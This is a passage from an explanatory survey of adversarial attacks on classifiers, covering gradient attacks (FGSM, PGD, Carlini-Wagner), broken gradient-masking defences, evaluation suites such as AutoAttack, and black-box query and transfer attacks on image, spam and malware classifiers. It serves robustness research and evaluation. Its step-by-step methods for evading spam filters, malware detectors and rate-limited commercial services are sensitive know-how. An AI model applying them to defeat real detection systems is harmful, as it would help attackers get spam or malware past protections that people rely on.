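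If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel. When every weight has size m, the movement averages zero and has a standard deviation of εm√n. The aligned change is therefore √n times as effective as a typical random one, even though both have the same length in any of the usual norms.

Suppose the input is a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, every weight has size 0.1, and the score has to move by 3 to change the label.

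| Change per coordinate | Movement of the score, aligned signs | Movement of the score, random signs (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 3 |

An aligned change of 0.003 per pixel is enough to reach the boundary. That is less than one grey level in an ordinary image file, so in practice the attacker would change each pixel by one level. A random change of 0.01 per pixel would reach the boundary only in a 30-standard-deviation event. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of that is less than 1 in 10¹⁹⁵. Random testing would therefore almost certainly miss an error that an attacker who has the model can find with one calculation.

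The signs needn't all be right, either. At 0.01 per pixel, a change with 65% of its signs right moves the score by (0.65 − 0.35) × 10 = 3. So a huge number of changes succeed in this example, but they are a vanishingly small share of all possible changes.

A neural network isn't linear, but for a small change η its loss is roughly the loss at x plus the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient. The same reasoning then applies with the gradient in place of the weights, and gives the fast gradient sign method:

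x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

Here y is the correct label and ∇ₓ stands for the gradient with respect to the input. For a logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s, this single step is exactly the most damaging change within the budget. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried it on models with ten labels:

| Model | Data | ε | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
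|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network (linear pieces) | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network (strongly nonlinear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A change of 0.25 is easy to see on an MNIST digit, though people can still read the digit easily. On an ImageNet photograph, a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest that an ordinary image file can store, fooled GoogLeNet, a leading network.

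### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from these results that networks have adversarial examples because they are too linear, whereas the 2013 paper had suggested extreme nonlinearity as a possible cause. They pointed out that developers deliberately build networks from nearly linear parts because this makes them easier to train.

For one digit, they kept the direction of the change fixed and varied its size. The network's scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of sizes, which doesn't fit the idea that errors lie in tiny scattered pockets. They also trained a network on digits with a random change of +0.25 or −0.25 in every pixel. It still got 86.2% of the gradient-sign images wrong, only slightly fewer than the 89.4% an ordinary network got wrong. The arithmetic predicts this, because random changes hardly move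 the score and so make easy training examples.

The result for the RBF network is harder to interpret. Each of its units responds only to inputs near a stored point, so the network is far from linear. This made it less sure of its errors, with confidence falling from 60.6% on clean digits to 1.2% on the altered digits it mislabelled, but it still mislabelled more than half of the altered digits.

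Carlini and Wagner (2016) provide some independent support in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. For 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they followed the straight line from each image to an adversarial example. The wrong label's score rose almost linearly along that line, with a correlation above 0.9.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) concludes the opposite, that the linear explanation's basic assumption is false. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at their edges. If the linear explanation were right, an image and its gradient-sign version would lie on the same piece. The study found that they lie on different pieces, and that there is more nonlinearity in the gradient-sign direction than in a random direction.

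Both findings can be true, because a line made of many short pieces may still be nearly straight. The network is not strictly linear between the image and the error, but an attack only needs the gradient at the start to remain a fair guide for some distance. That distance is limited. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites an ImageNet experiment in which the error rate under the fast gradient sign method stayed between about 63% and 69% for every ε from 2 to 32 grey levels. On a linear classifier, a change 16 times as large would move the score 16 times as far and should fool many more images.

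The argument also does little to explain why the margin is so small. The clean score in the example is a sum of 10,000 terms, and if most of them had the same sign, the margin would be in the hundreds and a change of 0.01 would not alter the classification. Having many coordinates strengthens the attack, but it could also make the correct answer more secure.

### Many small steps

If the gradient is a good guide only for a short distance, the attacker can take a short step and compute it again. This is the idea of projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and others made the centre of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They describe robustness as a contest in which the attacker picks the change that raises the loss most and the developer picks the weights that keep this worst loss low. PGD is an approximate way of playing the attacker's side. With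 a budget of ε per pixel and a step size of α, it works as follows:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point that differs from it by at most ε in each pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
3. Raise every pixel whose gradient is positive by α, and lower every pixel whose gradient is negative by α.
4. Return any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value to that limit, and any pixel outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end of it.
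5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, and keep the image with the highest loss.
6. If the classifier still gets this image right, start again from another random point.

Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, ε is 0.03 and α is 0.01. Four upward steps would take it to 0.54, so the projection after the fourth step moves it back to 0.53. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) explains that this projection enforces both the attacker's budget and the rules for a valid input. Under an l2 budget, the attack follows the gradient rather than its signs, and if the whole change is longer than ε, the projection shortens it to ε.

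Repeated steps matter most when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Carlini and Wagner picked target labels at random for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The single-step method produced the chosen label for 2% of the photographs, no matter how large a change it was allowed to make. An iterated version produced it for 99%, with an average change of 0.01 per pixel. This version is much like PGD but without the random start.

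The loss has many peaks, and each run climbs whichever one lies uphill from its starting point. According to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), Mądry and others found that many runs from random starts ended in similar peaks, and argued that PGD is therefore the strongest attack possible with gradients alone. This is reassuring for the networks they tested, but runs that all rely on the same misleading gradient could also end in similar peaks, so similar results don't prove that the runs have found the highest one.

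### Looking for the smallest change

PGD tests whether there is an error within a chosen distance. To estimate the distance itself, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, proposed a method that treats the network as linear, solves that simpler problem exactly, and repeats. If a linear classifier with two labels has the score z and the gradient w, the shortest path to the boundary is a projection:

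r = −z·w / ‖w‖₂²

For the two-pixel classifier from the beginning, z = 0.5 and w = (4, −3), so r = −0.5 × (4, −3)/25 = (−0.08, 0.06), the same change that took the image exactly to the boundary. It is the shortest such change in straight-line distance, but not in the l-infinity norm, because a gradient-sign change reaches the boundary by changing each pixel by about 0.071, which is less than 0.08. With more than two labels, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary between the current label and each other label, then moves toward the nearest one.

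On a curved boundary, the first projection usually misses, so DeepFool computes a new gradient where it landed and projects again. Suppose the score is x² − 1 and the input is x = 3, so the boundary is at x = 1. The first projection lands at 1.67, the second at 1.13 and the third at 1.01, and DeepFool then moves the input slightly further to cross the boundary. This takes few steps but isn't guaranteed to reach the closest boundary.

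Carlini and Wagner built a slower and more thorough search. To give image x a chosen wrong label t, it solves:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^m

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Zᵢ(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

Zᵢ is the network's raw score for label i, before the network converts the scores to probabilities. With κ = 0, f is the amount by which label t trails the leading label, and it is zero once t leads. Only the first term is then left, so the search can work on shrinking the change. An attacker who wants a confident mistake can set a larger κ, which makes the search continue until t leads by κ.

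The form is the same as in the 2013 search, with f in place of the loss. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f and found a factor of three between the best and the worst. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when the weight c was below 0.1, because changing the label counted for too little. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but it moved to the boundary too quickly and ended with larger changes. They therefore use repeated halving to look for the smallest c that works. To keep the pixels valid, they write each one as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and search over v instead.

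With this extra work, the new attack finds errors closer to the original image than DeepFool does. On ImageNet, the average l2 change needed to produce any wrong label was 0.91 with DeepFool and 0.32 with the new attack. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.85 and 0.17, so using DeepFool to estimate the distance to the nearest error there would have overestimated it by a factor of five.

| Attack | What it optimises | When to prefer it |
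|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | The loss, in one step of size ε | When speed matters most, for example inside a training loop |
| PGD | The loss, anywhere within ε | For measuring robust accuracy at a fixed budget |
| DeepFool | The l2 distance to any wrong label | For quick distance estimates on many images |
| Carlini–Wagner | The l2 distance to a chosen label, balanced against the gap in scores | When the smallest change or a confident mistake is worth 10 to 100 times the computing time |

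### What a failed search proves

A successful attack proves that there is an error within the budget for that image, because anyone can run the classifier on the altered version and check the label. When an attack fails, there may be no error within the budget, or the search may have missed one. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that have no error within the budget. Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 images right and an attack finds errors within the budget for 400 of those. The robust accuracy is then at most 55%, and a better attack could lower that bound, possibly to zero. As with the 2013 search, the size of a successful change is only an upper bound on d(x, E).

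Ruling out an error means accounting for every point within the budget. In many networks, each unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Among inputs that turn on the same units, the network is linear and the nearest error is easy to compute. But 1,000 units have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on-off patterns, too many to check one at a time. Carlini and Wagner noted in 2016 that all attempts to prove a lower bound on the distance to the nearest error had needed approximations, which can make the bound much lower than the true distance.

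The upper bound from attacks and the lower bound from a proof can be close. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested an MNIST classifier whose developers had reported a robust accuracy of 96.38% for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Stronger attacks reduced this to 93.96%, and a mathematical proof guaranteed at least 93.32%. The true value is between these two figures, so only 64 of the 10,000 test images are undecided. For CIFAR-10 and large budgets, classifiers with such proofs could not yet match the robust accuracy that others showed under attack, so most evaluations had only the upper bound.

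### When the gradient leads nowhere

An upper bound can be far above the true value if the attack relies on a gradient that doesn't lead to the errors. If we multiply both weights of the two-pixel classifier by 1,000, the score becomes 4000x₁ − 3000x₂. Every image keeps its label, so the error set and all the distances to it stay the same. But the score of the image (0.5, 0.5) is now 500, and the probability of label B is about e^(−500), which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss is then also zero, so PGD cannot take a step. The classifier would appear perfectly robust at this image, even though a change of 0.072 per pixel still causes an error.

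Something very similar happened with defensive distillation, a defence that had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Its developers trained a network with its scores divided by a constant, such as 100, then removed the division when they used the network. The network had learned to make up for the division with much larger scores. In Carlini and Wagner's copy, the average total size of the scores was 482, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. This made the gradient of the loss almost always zero, so earlier attacks failed. Carlini and Wagner's own attack avoids this problem by using the raw scores, and it succeeded on every image. On MNIST, the average change it needed rose only from 1.76 for an ordinary network to 2.2 for the distilled one.

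Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, then checked how common such failures were among nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on hiding the gradient. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits that each paper had set. Three of the broken defences show the main ways to hide a gradient. The figures are the accuracy that remained when each pixel could change by up to 0.031, or about 8 grey levels.

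| Defence | Why the gradient was no use | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | It was zero or undefined | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | It changed with every run | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | It vanished or exploded over many steps | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel's grey level into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding forwards but computed the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth ramp. This gradient was slightly wrong, but accurate enough for the attack to work. Against random resizing, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, an attack that the defence's developers had considered computationally impossible.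 PixelDefend uses a second network to clean up each image in a long series of steps, and they again used a simple approximation of the cleaning to compute the gradient.

Hidden gradients can also spoil a defence that would otherwise work. A network that combined thermometer encoding with training on adversarial examples had a reported accuracy of 80%. Under the new attack this fell to 30%, while the same kind of training without the encoding gave about 50%. The attack used in training had been too weak to teach the network to withstand a strong one.

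Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspicious:

- A single step finds more errors than many small steps.
- An attack without access to the gradient finds more errors than one with it.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.
- Random sampling finds errors where the gradient attack found none.
- A larger budget does not lead to more errors.

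None of these should happen when the search works properly. An attacker with no limit on the change, for example, could replace the image with one from another class. But a defence can show none of the five signs and still have hidden gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) observe that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that add random noise. They argue that it cannot be conclusive because it does not cover every case of hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete.

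### Testing with several attacks at once

Evaluators often made less exotic mistakes too, such as choosing a poor step size or trying only one attack. Croce and Hein wanted a test that needs no tuning, and combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with steps of 2ε, check at intervals whether at least 75% of recent steps have raised the objective, and if not, halve the step and return to the best point so far. One uses the ordinary loss. The other uses a new objective that, for a correctly labelled image, is:

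−(highest score − second-highest score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For the scores 10, 7 and 4, this is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change the result, so a developer can no longer stop the attack by inflating the scores. AutoAttack uses a variant aimed at particular wrong labels. Of the other two attacks, FAB looks for the smallest successful change. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, without using the gradient. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

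The variety was necessary. One CIFAR-10 classifier got 79.28% of clean images right, and FAB found no errors near any of them. The two PGD versions lowered its accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%. All four together lowered it to 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% reported in the original paper.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers with published defences, not counting those with random components. In all but one case, the robust accuracy was lower than the published figure, in 13 cases by more than ten percentage points. One MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and others trained on PGD examples fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

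On the MNIST network from the same group, Square Attack, which doesn't use the gradient, left an accuracy of 88.56%, while the best gradient attack left 90.57%. It is on the list of suspicious results for an attack without the gradient to find more errors, and here it meant that the gradient was an imperfect guide to the errors near this network's inputs. It didn't mean that the defence had failed, because all four attacks together still left an accuracy of 88.50%.

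Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack. AutoAttack is also fixed, so a developer can test defences against it until one happens to pass. Athalye and colleagues argue that a proper evaluation needs an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works.

PGD by itself is still widely used, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. How far to trust a PGD result depends heavily on details such as the objective. Across 43 of the defended classifiers in Croce and Hein's study, average accuracy under the best ordinary version of PGD was 54.84% with the usual loss and 50.47% with the new objective. The gap can be much wider for a single classifier. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy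 against their improved PGD with the usual loss, but 0% when they changed the objective.

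## How an attacker without the model's internals finds errors

Most attackers cannot compute a gradient, because the classifier runs on someone else's computer and they don't know its weights. Researchers call this black-box access. Some of these attackers can see the classifier's score for every label, and some can see only the winning label. Others see none of the target's outputs and have to work on a similar model instead. The error set is the same in each case, but the attacker may have to send the classifier many more inputs, called queries, to find an error.

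### Learning a linear filter from its answers

Lowd and Meek, who had objected that real spammers do not know the filter, worked out how much a spammer could learn by sending test messages. Their spammer has one message that the filter blocks, one that it lets through, and an ideal message xᵃ that they would like to send. Departing from the ideal has a cost:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The spammer must find the lowest-cost message that the filter lets through. The number of queries must be polynomial in the number of features and in the length of the numbers that describe the filter and the two messages. This is easier than copying the filter, because the spammer needs only one good message and can ignore the rest of the boundary.

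If the features vary continuously, an attacker can solve the problem with a series of line searches. In the earlier two-pixel example, the classifier's weights of 4 and −3 are now hidden from the attacker, who knows only that (0.5, 0.5) gets the label A and (0.1, 0.5) gets the label B.

1. Turn the first image into the second, one pixel at a time, until the label changes. It changes with the first pixel, so that pixel has a weight other than zero.
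2. Keep halving the interval between 0.5 and 0.1 to find where the label changes, which is at 0.375.
3. Step back from the boundary by a known amount, such as 0.03, to (0.405, 0.5).
4. Search along the second pixel from there. The label changes at 0.54, so raising the second pixel by 0.04 cancels a rise of 0.03 in the first. The second weight must be three quarters the size of the first, with the opposite sign.

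The attacker now knows the whole boundary, 4x₁ = 3x₂. If the size of a change is the sum of the changes to each pixel, the smallest change that crosses the boundary from (0.5, 0.5) lowers the first pixel by 0.125 and leaves the second alone. Changing one feature is always enough under this kind of measure, even if changes to some features count more than others. The best feature is the one with the largest weight in the classifier relative to how much its changes count. Lowd and Meek prove that the method gets as close to the smallest change as the attacker likes with a polynomial number of queries. Ten halvings narrow an interval to about a thousandth of its length, so at ten queries per pixel, a linear MNIST classifier would take about 8,000 queries.

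Words are either in a message or not, so a spammer has no line to search along. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given word can affect the filter's answer is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The spammer doesn't need to know which words can affect the answer. They start with the legitimate message, which differs from the ideal spam in many words, and undo the differences one at a time as long as the filter still lets the message through. They also try replacing two differences with one new one. If all changes count equally, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes needed to get past the filter.

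To test this, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One filter set its weights using naive Bayes and the other using maximum entropy. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated spammer could change only words from a list.

| Filter | Words the spammer could use | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
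| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common ones | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common ones | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

More than half the time, the spammer came within 17% of the fewest possible changes, and in the worst case needed 50% more than the minimum. The shorter list cut the typical number of queries at least tenfold and required only a few extra words. These figures leave out the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum-entropy runs in which the spammer never found a first word that mattered. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and they expected a spammer with some knowledge of the subject to need far fewer queries.

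### When the classifier reports its scores

A score gives an attacker more information than a label because it shows the effect of changes too small to alter the label. The attacker can raise one colour value in the image by a small amount h, see how much the loss changes, and divide by h to estimate that value's entry in the gradient. This method, called finite differences, takes one query per colour value and one for the unaltered image. A typical ImageNet input has about 150,000 colour values. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) cites a limit of 1,800 requests per minute on Google's image service at the time. At that rate, one gradient would take about 83 minutes, and PGD needs a new one at every step.

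But an attacker rarely needs the whole gradient. In the earlier linear example, the image had 10,000 pixels with weights of size 0.1, and the score had to move by 3. If each pixel can change by at most 0.01, changing one in the right direction moves the score by up to 0.001, so 3,000 pixels are enough. The attacker can take pixels in random order, raise each one, and lower it instead if the score moves the wrong way. This takes at most 6,000 queries and leaves 7,000 pixels unchanged.

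On ImageNet, SimBA, an attack that tries randomly chosen coordinates, succeeded more than 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 of an image's 150,000 coordinates (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023, *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*).

Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, also searches at random but changes a block of pixels at once. It picks a random square, changes the colours inside it as much as the budget allows, and keeps the result if the correct label's lead has shrunk. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

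Developers can make scores less useful to attackers. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, point out that random elements in a network disturb the small score differences these attacks measure, and that some training methods leave the loss nearly flat around each input. They add that real services rarely report scores.

### When the attacker sees only labels

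Multiplying the two-pixel classifier's weights by 1,000 made its loss so flat that PGD could not take a step, and finite differences would fail for the same reason. But the multiplication changed no labels, so it doesn't affect an attacker who uses only labels.

Such an attacker has a different problem. Around a correctly labelled image, every small change gets the same answer, which gives no hint of where to go. Brendel and colleagues therefore start on the wrong side of the boundary and work back towards the original. Their Boundary Attack has four steps:

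1. Start with any image that gets a different label, such as random static. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label, start with a photograph that has it.
2. Take a small random step sideways, staying at the same distance from the original.
3. Take a small step straight towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong, discard it if not, and go back to step 2.

The attack adjusts both step lengths as it goes. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of these steps should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the attack shortens the sideways steps. The steps towards the original also become shorter as the image gets closer, and the search ends when they are almost zero.

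Brendel and colleagues compared the results with those of three attacks that use the gradient. The figures below show the typical root-mean-square change per pixel, so smaller is better.

| Attack | What it uses | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | Gradient | 0.20 | 0.0050 | 0.0010 |
| DeepFool | Gradient | 0.066 | 0.0024 | 0.00027 |
| Carlini–Wagner | Gradient | 0.047 | 0.0027 | 0.00047 |
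| Boundary Attack | Labels | 0.060 | 0.0024 | 0.00032 |

Using only the model's labels, the Boundary Attack found errors about as close to the original images as the better gradient attacks did. The comparison probably favours it slightly. Carlini and Wagner's attack did worse than DeepFool on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in this comparison, although Carlini and Wagner had found errors much closer than DeepFool's on both. Brendel and colleagues ran the Carlini and Wagner attack with its default settings, so more careful tuning might have put it ahead. They also used the Boundary Attack on two commercial Clarifai models, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities, without knowing how either worked.

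The drawback is the number of queries. The Boundary Attack discards every step that makes the label right again, even though the answer shows something about where the boundary lies. Chen and colleagues designed HopSkipJump to use that information. It repeats three operations:

1. **Find the boundary.** Take an image with a wrong label and halve the line between it and the original until the two ends are almost together.
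2. **Estimate which way the boundary faces.** From this boundary point xₜ, try B random directions u₁, …, u_B, each of length 1, and query the image a tiny distance δ away in each one. Let φ be 1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The estimate is (1/B) Σ φ(xₜ + δu_b)·u_b, so directions that lead to errors count positively and the others negatively.
3. **Step away from the boundary.** Move in the estimated direction, deeper into the wrong label's region, and halve the step if it overshoots and the label becomes right again. Then return to the first operation.

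The two-pixel classifier shows why moving away from the boundary helps. Starting from (0.1, 0.5), the first search reaches the boundary at (0.375, 0.5), which is 0.125 from the original. Suppose the attacker then tries steps left, right, up and down. Left and up give the wrong label, so the attacker estimates that the perpendicular to the boundary points diagonally up and to the left. The true perpendicular is (−0.8, 0.6), about eight degrees away. A step of 0.1 along the diagonal leads to (0.30, 0.57), and a second search back towards the original ends at (0.40, 0.54). This point is 0.105 from the original, and the shortest possible distance is 0.1.

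The estimate is much rougher when the image has many pixels. For a flat boundary in 150,000 dimensions, 1,000 queries give a direction whose cosine with the true perpendicular is about 0.065, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is 25 times the cosine of 0.0026 that a single random direction would typically have. The 1,000 queries would take about half a minute at Google's limit.

Chen and colleagues prove that, on a smooth boundary, the average estimate approaches the true perpendicular as δ shrinks. This holds only at the boundary, so each round begins by searching for it. They also prove that, with exact directions and suitable step sizes, the rounds converge to a point where the line back to the original meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest error has this property, but more distant ones can too, so the result is only an upper bound on d(x, E).

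According to *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, HopSkipJump needs smaller changes than the Boundary Attack and succeeds more often. *ADBA* (2024) reduces the number of queries further by comparing pairs of directions without measuring exactly how far the boundary is in either. If changes of equal length are made in both directions and only one alters the label, that direction is better. In tests on six ImageNet models, this method outperformed four leading label-only attacks. Chen and colleagues observe that a service may treat a burst of very similar images as fraud, so using fewer queries also makes an attack harder to notice.

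### Using one model's errors against another

An attacker who cannot query the target can make adversarial examples for a model of their own and send them to the target. This relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues saw transfer even between networks trained on separate data. The attacker can train the stand-in model on similar data or, if some queries are possible, on the target's outputs. Brendel and colleagues report that examples made to fool several stand-ins at once have fooled the target up to 100% of the time in certain settings. But they also mention that training the target on adversarial examples from several other models worked very well as a defence against such attacks in a 2017 competition.

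Adversarial examples can transfer between models only if the models' error sets overlap near ordinary inputs. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried to measure this overlap in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. For each input, they looked for as many mutually perpendicular changes as possible that caused an error, so that they would not count slight variations on one change separately.

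The gradient limits how many perpendicular directions can each cause an error. If the gradient points along the diagonal of a cube, it makes the same angle with three of the cube's edges, and a step along any of those edges raises the loss 58% as much as an equal step along the diagonal. If that is enough to cause an error, the attacker has three separate directions instead of one. In general, if an error needs only a fraction α of the gradient's full effect, there are up to 1/α² such directions, or 25 for α = 0.2. Tramèr and colleagues proved this for a linear loss and showed how to construct the directions. They then tried each one on a real network and on a second network with a different architecture.

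For Android malware, they used the DREBIN data reduced to 1,000 features and divided the most influential features into separate groups of at most ten. Each group served as one direction.

| Models | Directions that fooled the first model (average) | Directions that also fooled the second | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected networks, MNIST | 44.3 | 24.9 | 56% |
| Two convolutional networks, MNIST | 15.2 | 2.2 | 15% |
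| Two networks, DREBIN | 42 | 22 | 52% |

In the fully connected pair, where every unit takes input from the whole previous layer, random mixtures of the 44 directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. The errors therefore fill a connected region in many dimensions, so they are unlikely to lie in scattered pockets. Convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters, shared far fewer directions, but random mixtures of their directions still fooled the second network 63% of the time, perhaps because a mixture can lie closer to the gradient than any single direction in it.

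These changes are large for MNIST, with an l2 norm of up to 5, about three times what the 2013 search needed and well over the distance between the closest digits with different labels. Random noise of about this length leaves a digit readable, so most of the altered digits probably kept their true labels, but a smaller limit on the norm would give fewer directions. For the malware, Tramèr and colleagues checked that flipping ten random features caused no more errors than usual, but they did not check that the altered apps still worked. Pierazzi and colleagues later showed that keeping apps working is a serious obstacle.

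A second measurement helps explain the overlap. Tramèr and colleagues moved from each test input in a straight line until one model's label changed, then compared that distance with the distance at which another model's label changed. They did this towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest input of another class, and in a random direction. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the input in all three directions.

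In one pair of networks, the first network's boundary was 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction, and the second network's was on average 0.32 away from the first. Training the second network on adversarial examples increased this gap to 0.63. A change of about 2.3 would still cross both boundaries on average, well within the budget of 5. This fits the 2013 transfer results, where enlarged changes fooled other networks far more often.

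But two accurate but fragile models don't always share their errors. Tramèr and colleagues altered two central pixels in MNIST images of 3s and 7s. In the 3s, one pixel was positive and the other negative, while in the 7s both had the same sign. A linear model cannot use this pattern because neither pixel predicts the label by itself. A quadratic model can classify every image from the product of the two pixels. Changing whether the signs matched fooled the quadratic model but not the linear one, and the changes that fooled the linear model didn't fool the quadratic one. On the original 3s and 7s, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two kinds of model. The experiment is artificial, but it shows that transfer depends on what the models have learned from the data. One explanation of transfer is that models usually learn the same patterns.

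### One change for many inputs

The attacks described so far compute a new change for every input. A universal perturbation is a single change that makes a model misclassify many inputs, so an attacker can prepare it in advance and add it to new inputs.

Tramèr and colleagues built something close to this without using any model. They averaged all the 3s and all the 7s, took the difference between the two average images, and moved each digit a distance of 4 towards the other class's average. Every 3 therefore gets the same change, and every 7 gets the opposite change. Some images show a faint trace of another digit, but the true label remains obvious.

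| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

A similar shift, which changed fewer than ten of the 1,000 malware features on average, reduced the accuracy of two detectors from above 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network. An attacker could do this with only labelled data.

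An attacker who can compute gradients can often find a better universal perturbation. Dohmatob and colleagues collect the gradient directions at many inputs and find the direction they have most in common, the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix. In their experiments on simulated data and MNIST, this direction stood out clearly from the others, and moving new inputs along it fooled the classifier on a rapidly growing share of them as the allowed perturbation size increased.

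### Searching in only a few dimensions

A universal perturbation confines the attacker to one dimension of the input space. Dohmatob and colleagues study an attacker who can choose any change of length ε within a k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. They define the fooling rate as the share of inputs that such a change can push across the boundary.

For a linear classifier, only the part of the weight vector that lies in the subspace helps the attacker. If the subspace is random, the length of this part is about √(k/d) times that of the full vector, where k is the dimension of the subspace and d is the dimension of the input. An attacker limited to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions therefore keeps about 10% of the gradient's length, and can get the same effect with a change about ten times as long.

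We can put numbers to an example from Dohmatob and colleagues. Suppose the inputs have 10,000 coordinates, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, so that a typical input has length 100. The boundary passes through the centre of the distribution. The attacker may change the input by a length of 10, a tenth of the input's length, within a random subspace of 100 dimensions. Such a change can bring the input about 1 unit closer to the boundary. About 68% of the inputs on the side where the attacker starts are within 1 unit of the boundary, so the attacker can move them across.

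This makes SimBA's results look less surprising. Its 1,665 coordinates are only 1.1% of the total, but if the gradient is spread fairly evenly, the part of it along those coordinates is about a tenth as long as the whole gradient.

For nonlinear classifiers, Dohmatob and colleagues prove similar lower bounds if the gradient is large enough, does not change too quickly from input to input, and lies partly in the subspace. They show these conditions hold for certain wide networks with random weights, and for two-layer networks whose weights stay close to their starting values during training. They could not extend the proof to fully trained networks in general. In an experiment on a network trained to distinguish 0s from 8s, the fooling rate was at least as high as their formula predicted.

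The gradient must still have a nonzero component within the subspace. If the subspace is at right angles to the gradient everywhere, as it can be for a linear classifier, no change within it, however large, moves the input closer to the boundary.

### Helping a developer find confident mistakes

Someone who buys a classifier may have no access to its weights and no labelled data from their own field. They can pay a person to label a few inputs, but a random sample will contain few of the errors that the classifier makes with high confidence, which are the most worrying. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) uses a black-box attack to choose which inputs the person should label.

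They reason that a confident answer should be hard to change, so if a small change alters one, the classifier may be overconfident. Their method first trains a neural network to imitate the classifier's confidence on 50,000 artificial inputs. It then uses this copy's gradient to change each real input, step by step, until the original classifier gives a different label. Next, it fits a curve showing how large a change is normally needed at each level of confidence. The person labels the inputs that fall farthest below the curve. The changed inputs are used only to rank the originals, so any mistakes the person finds are on real, unaltered data.

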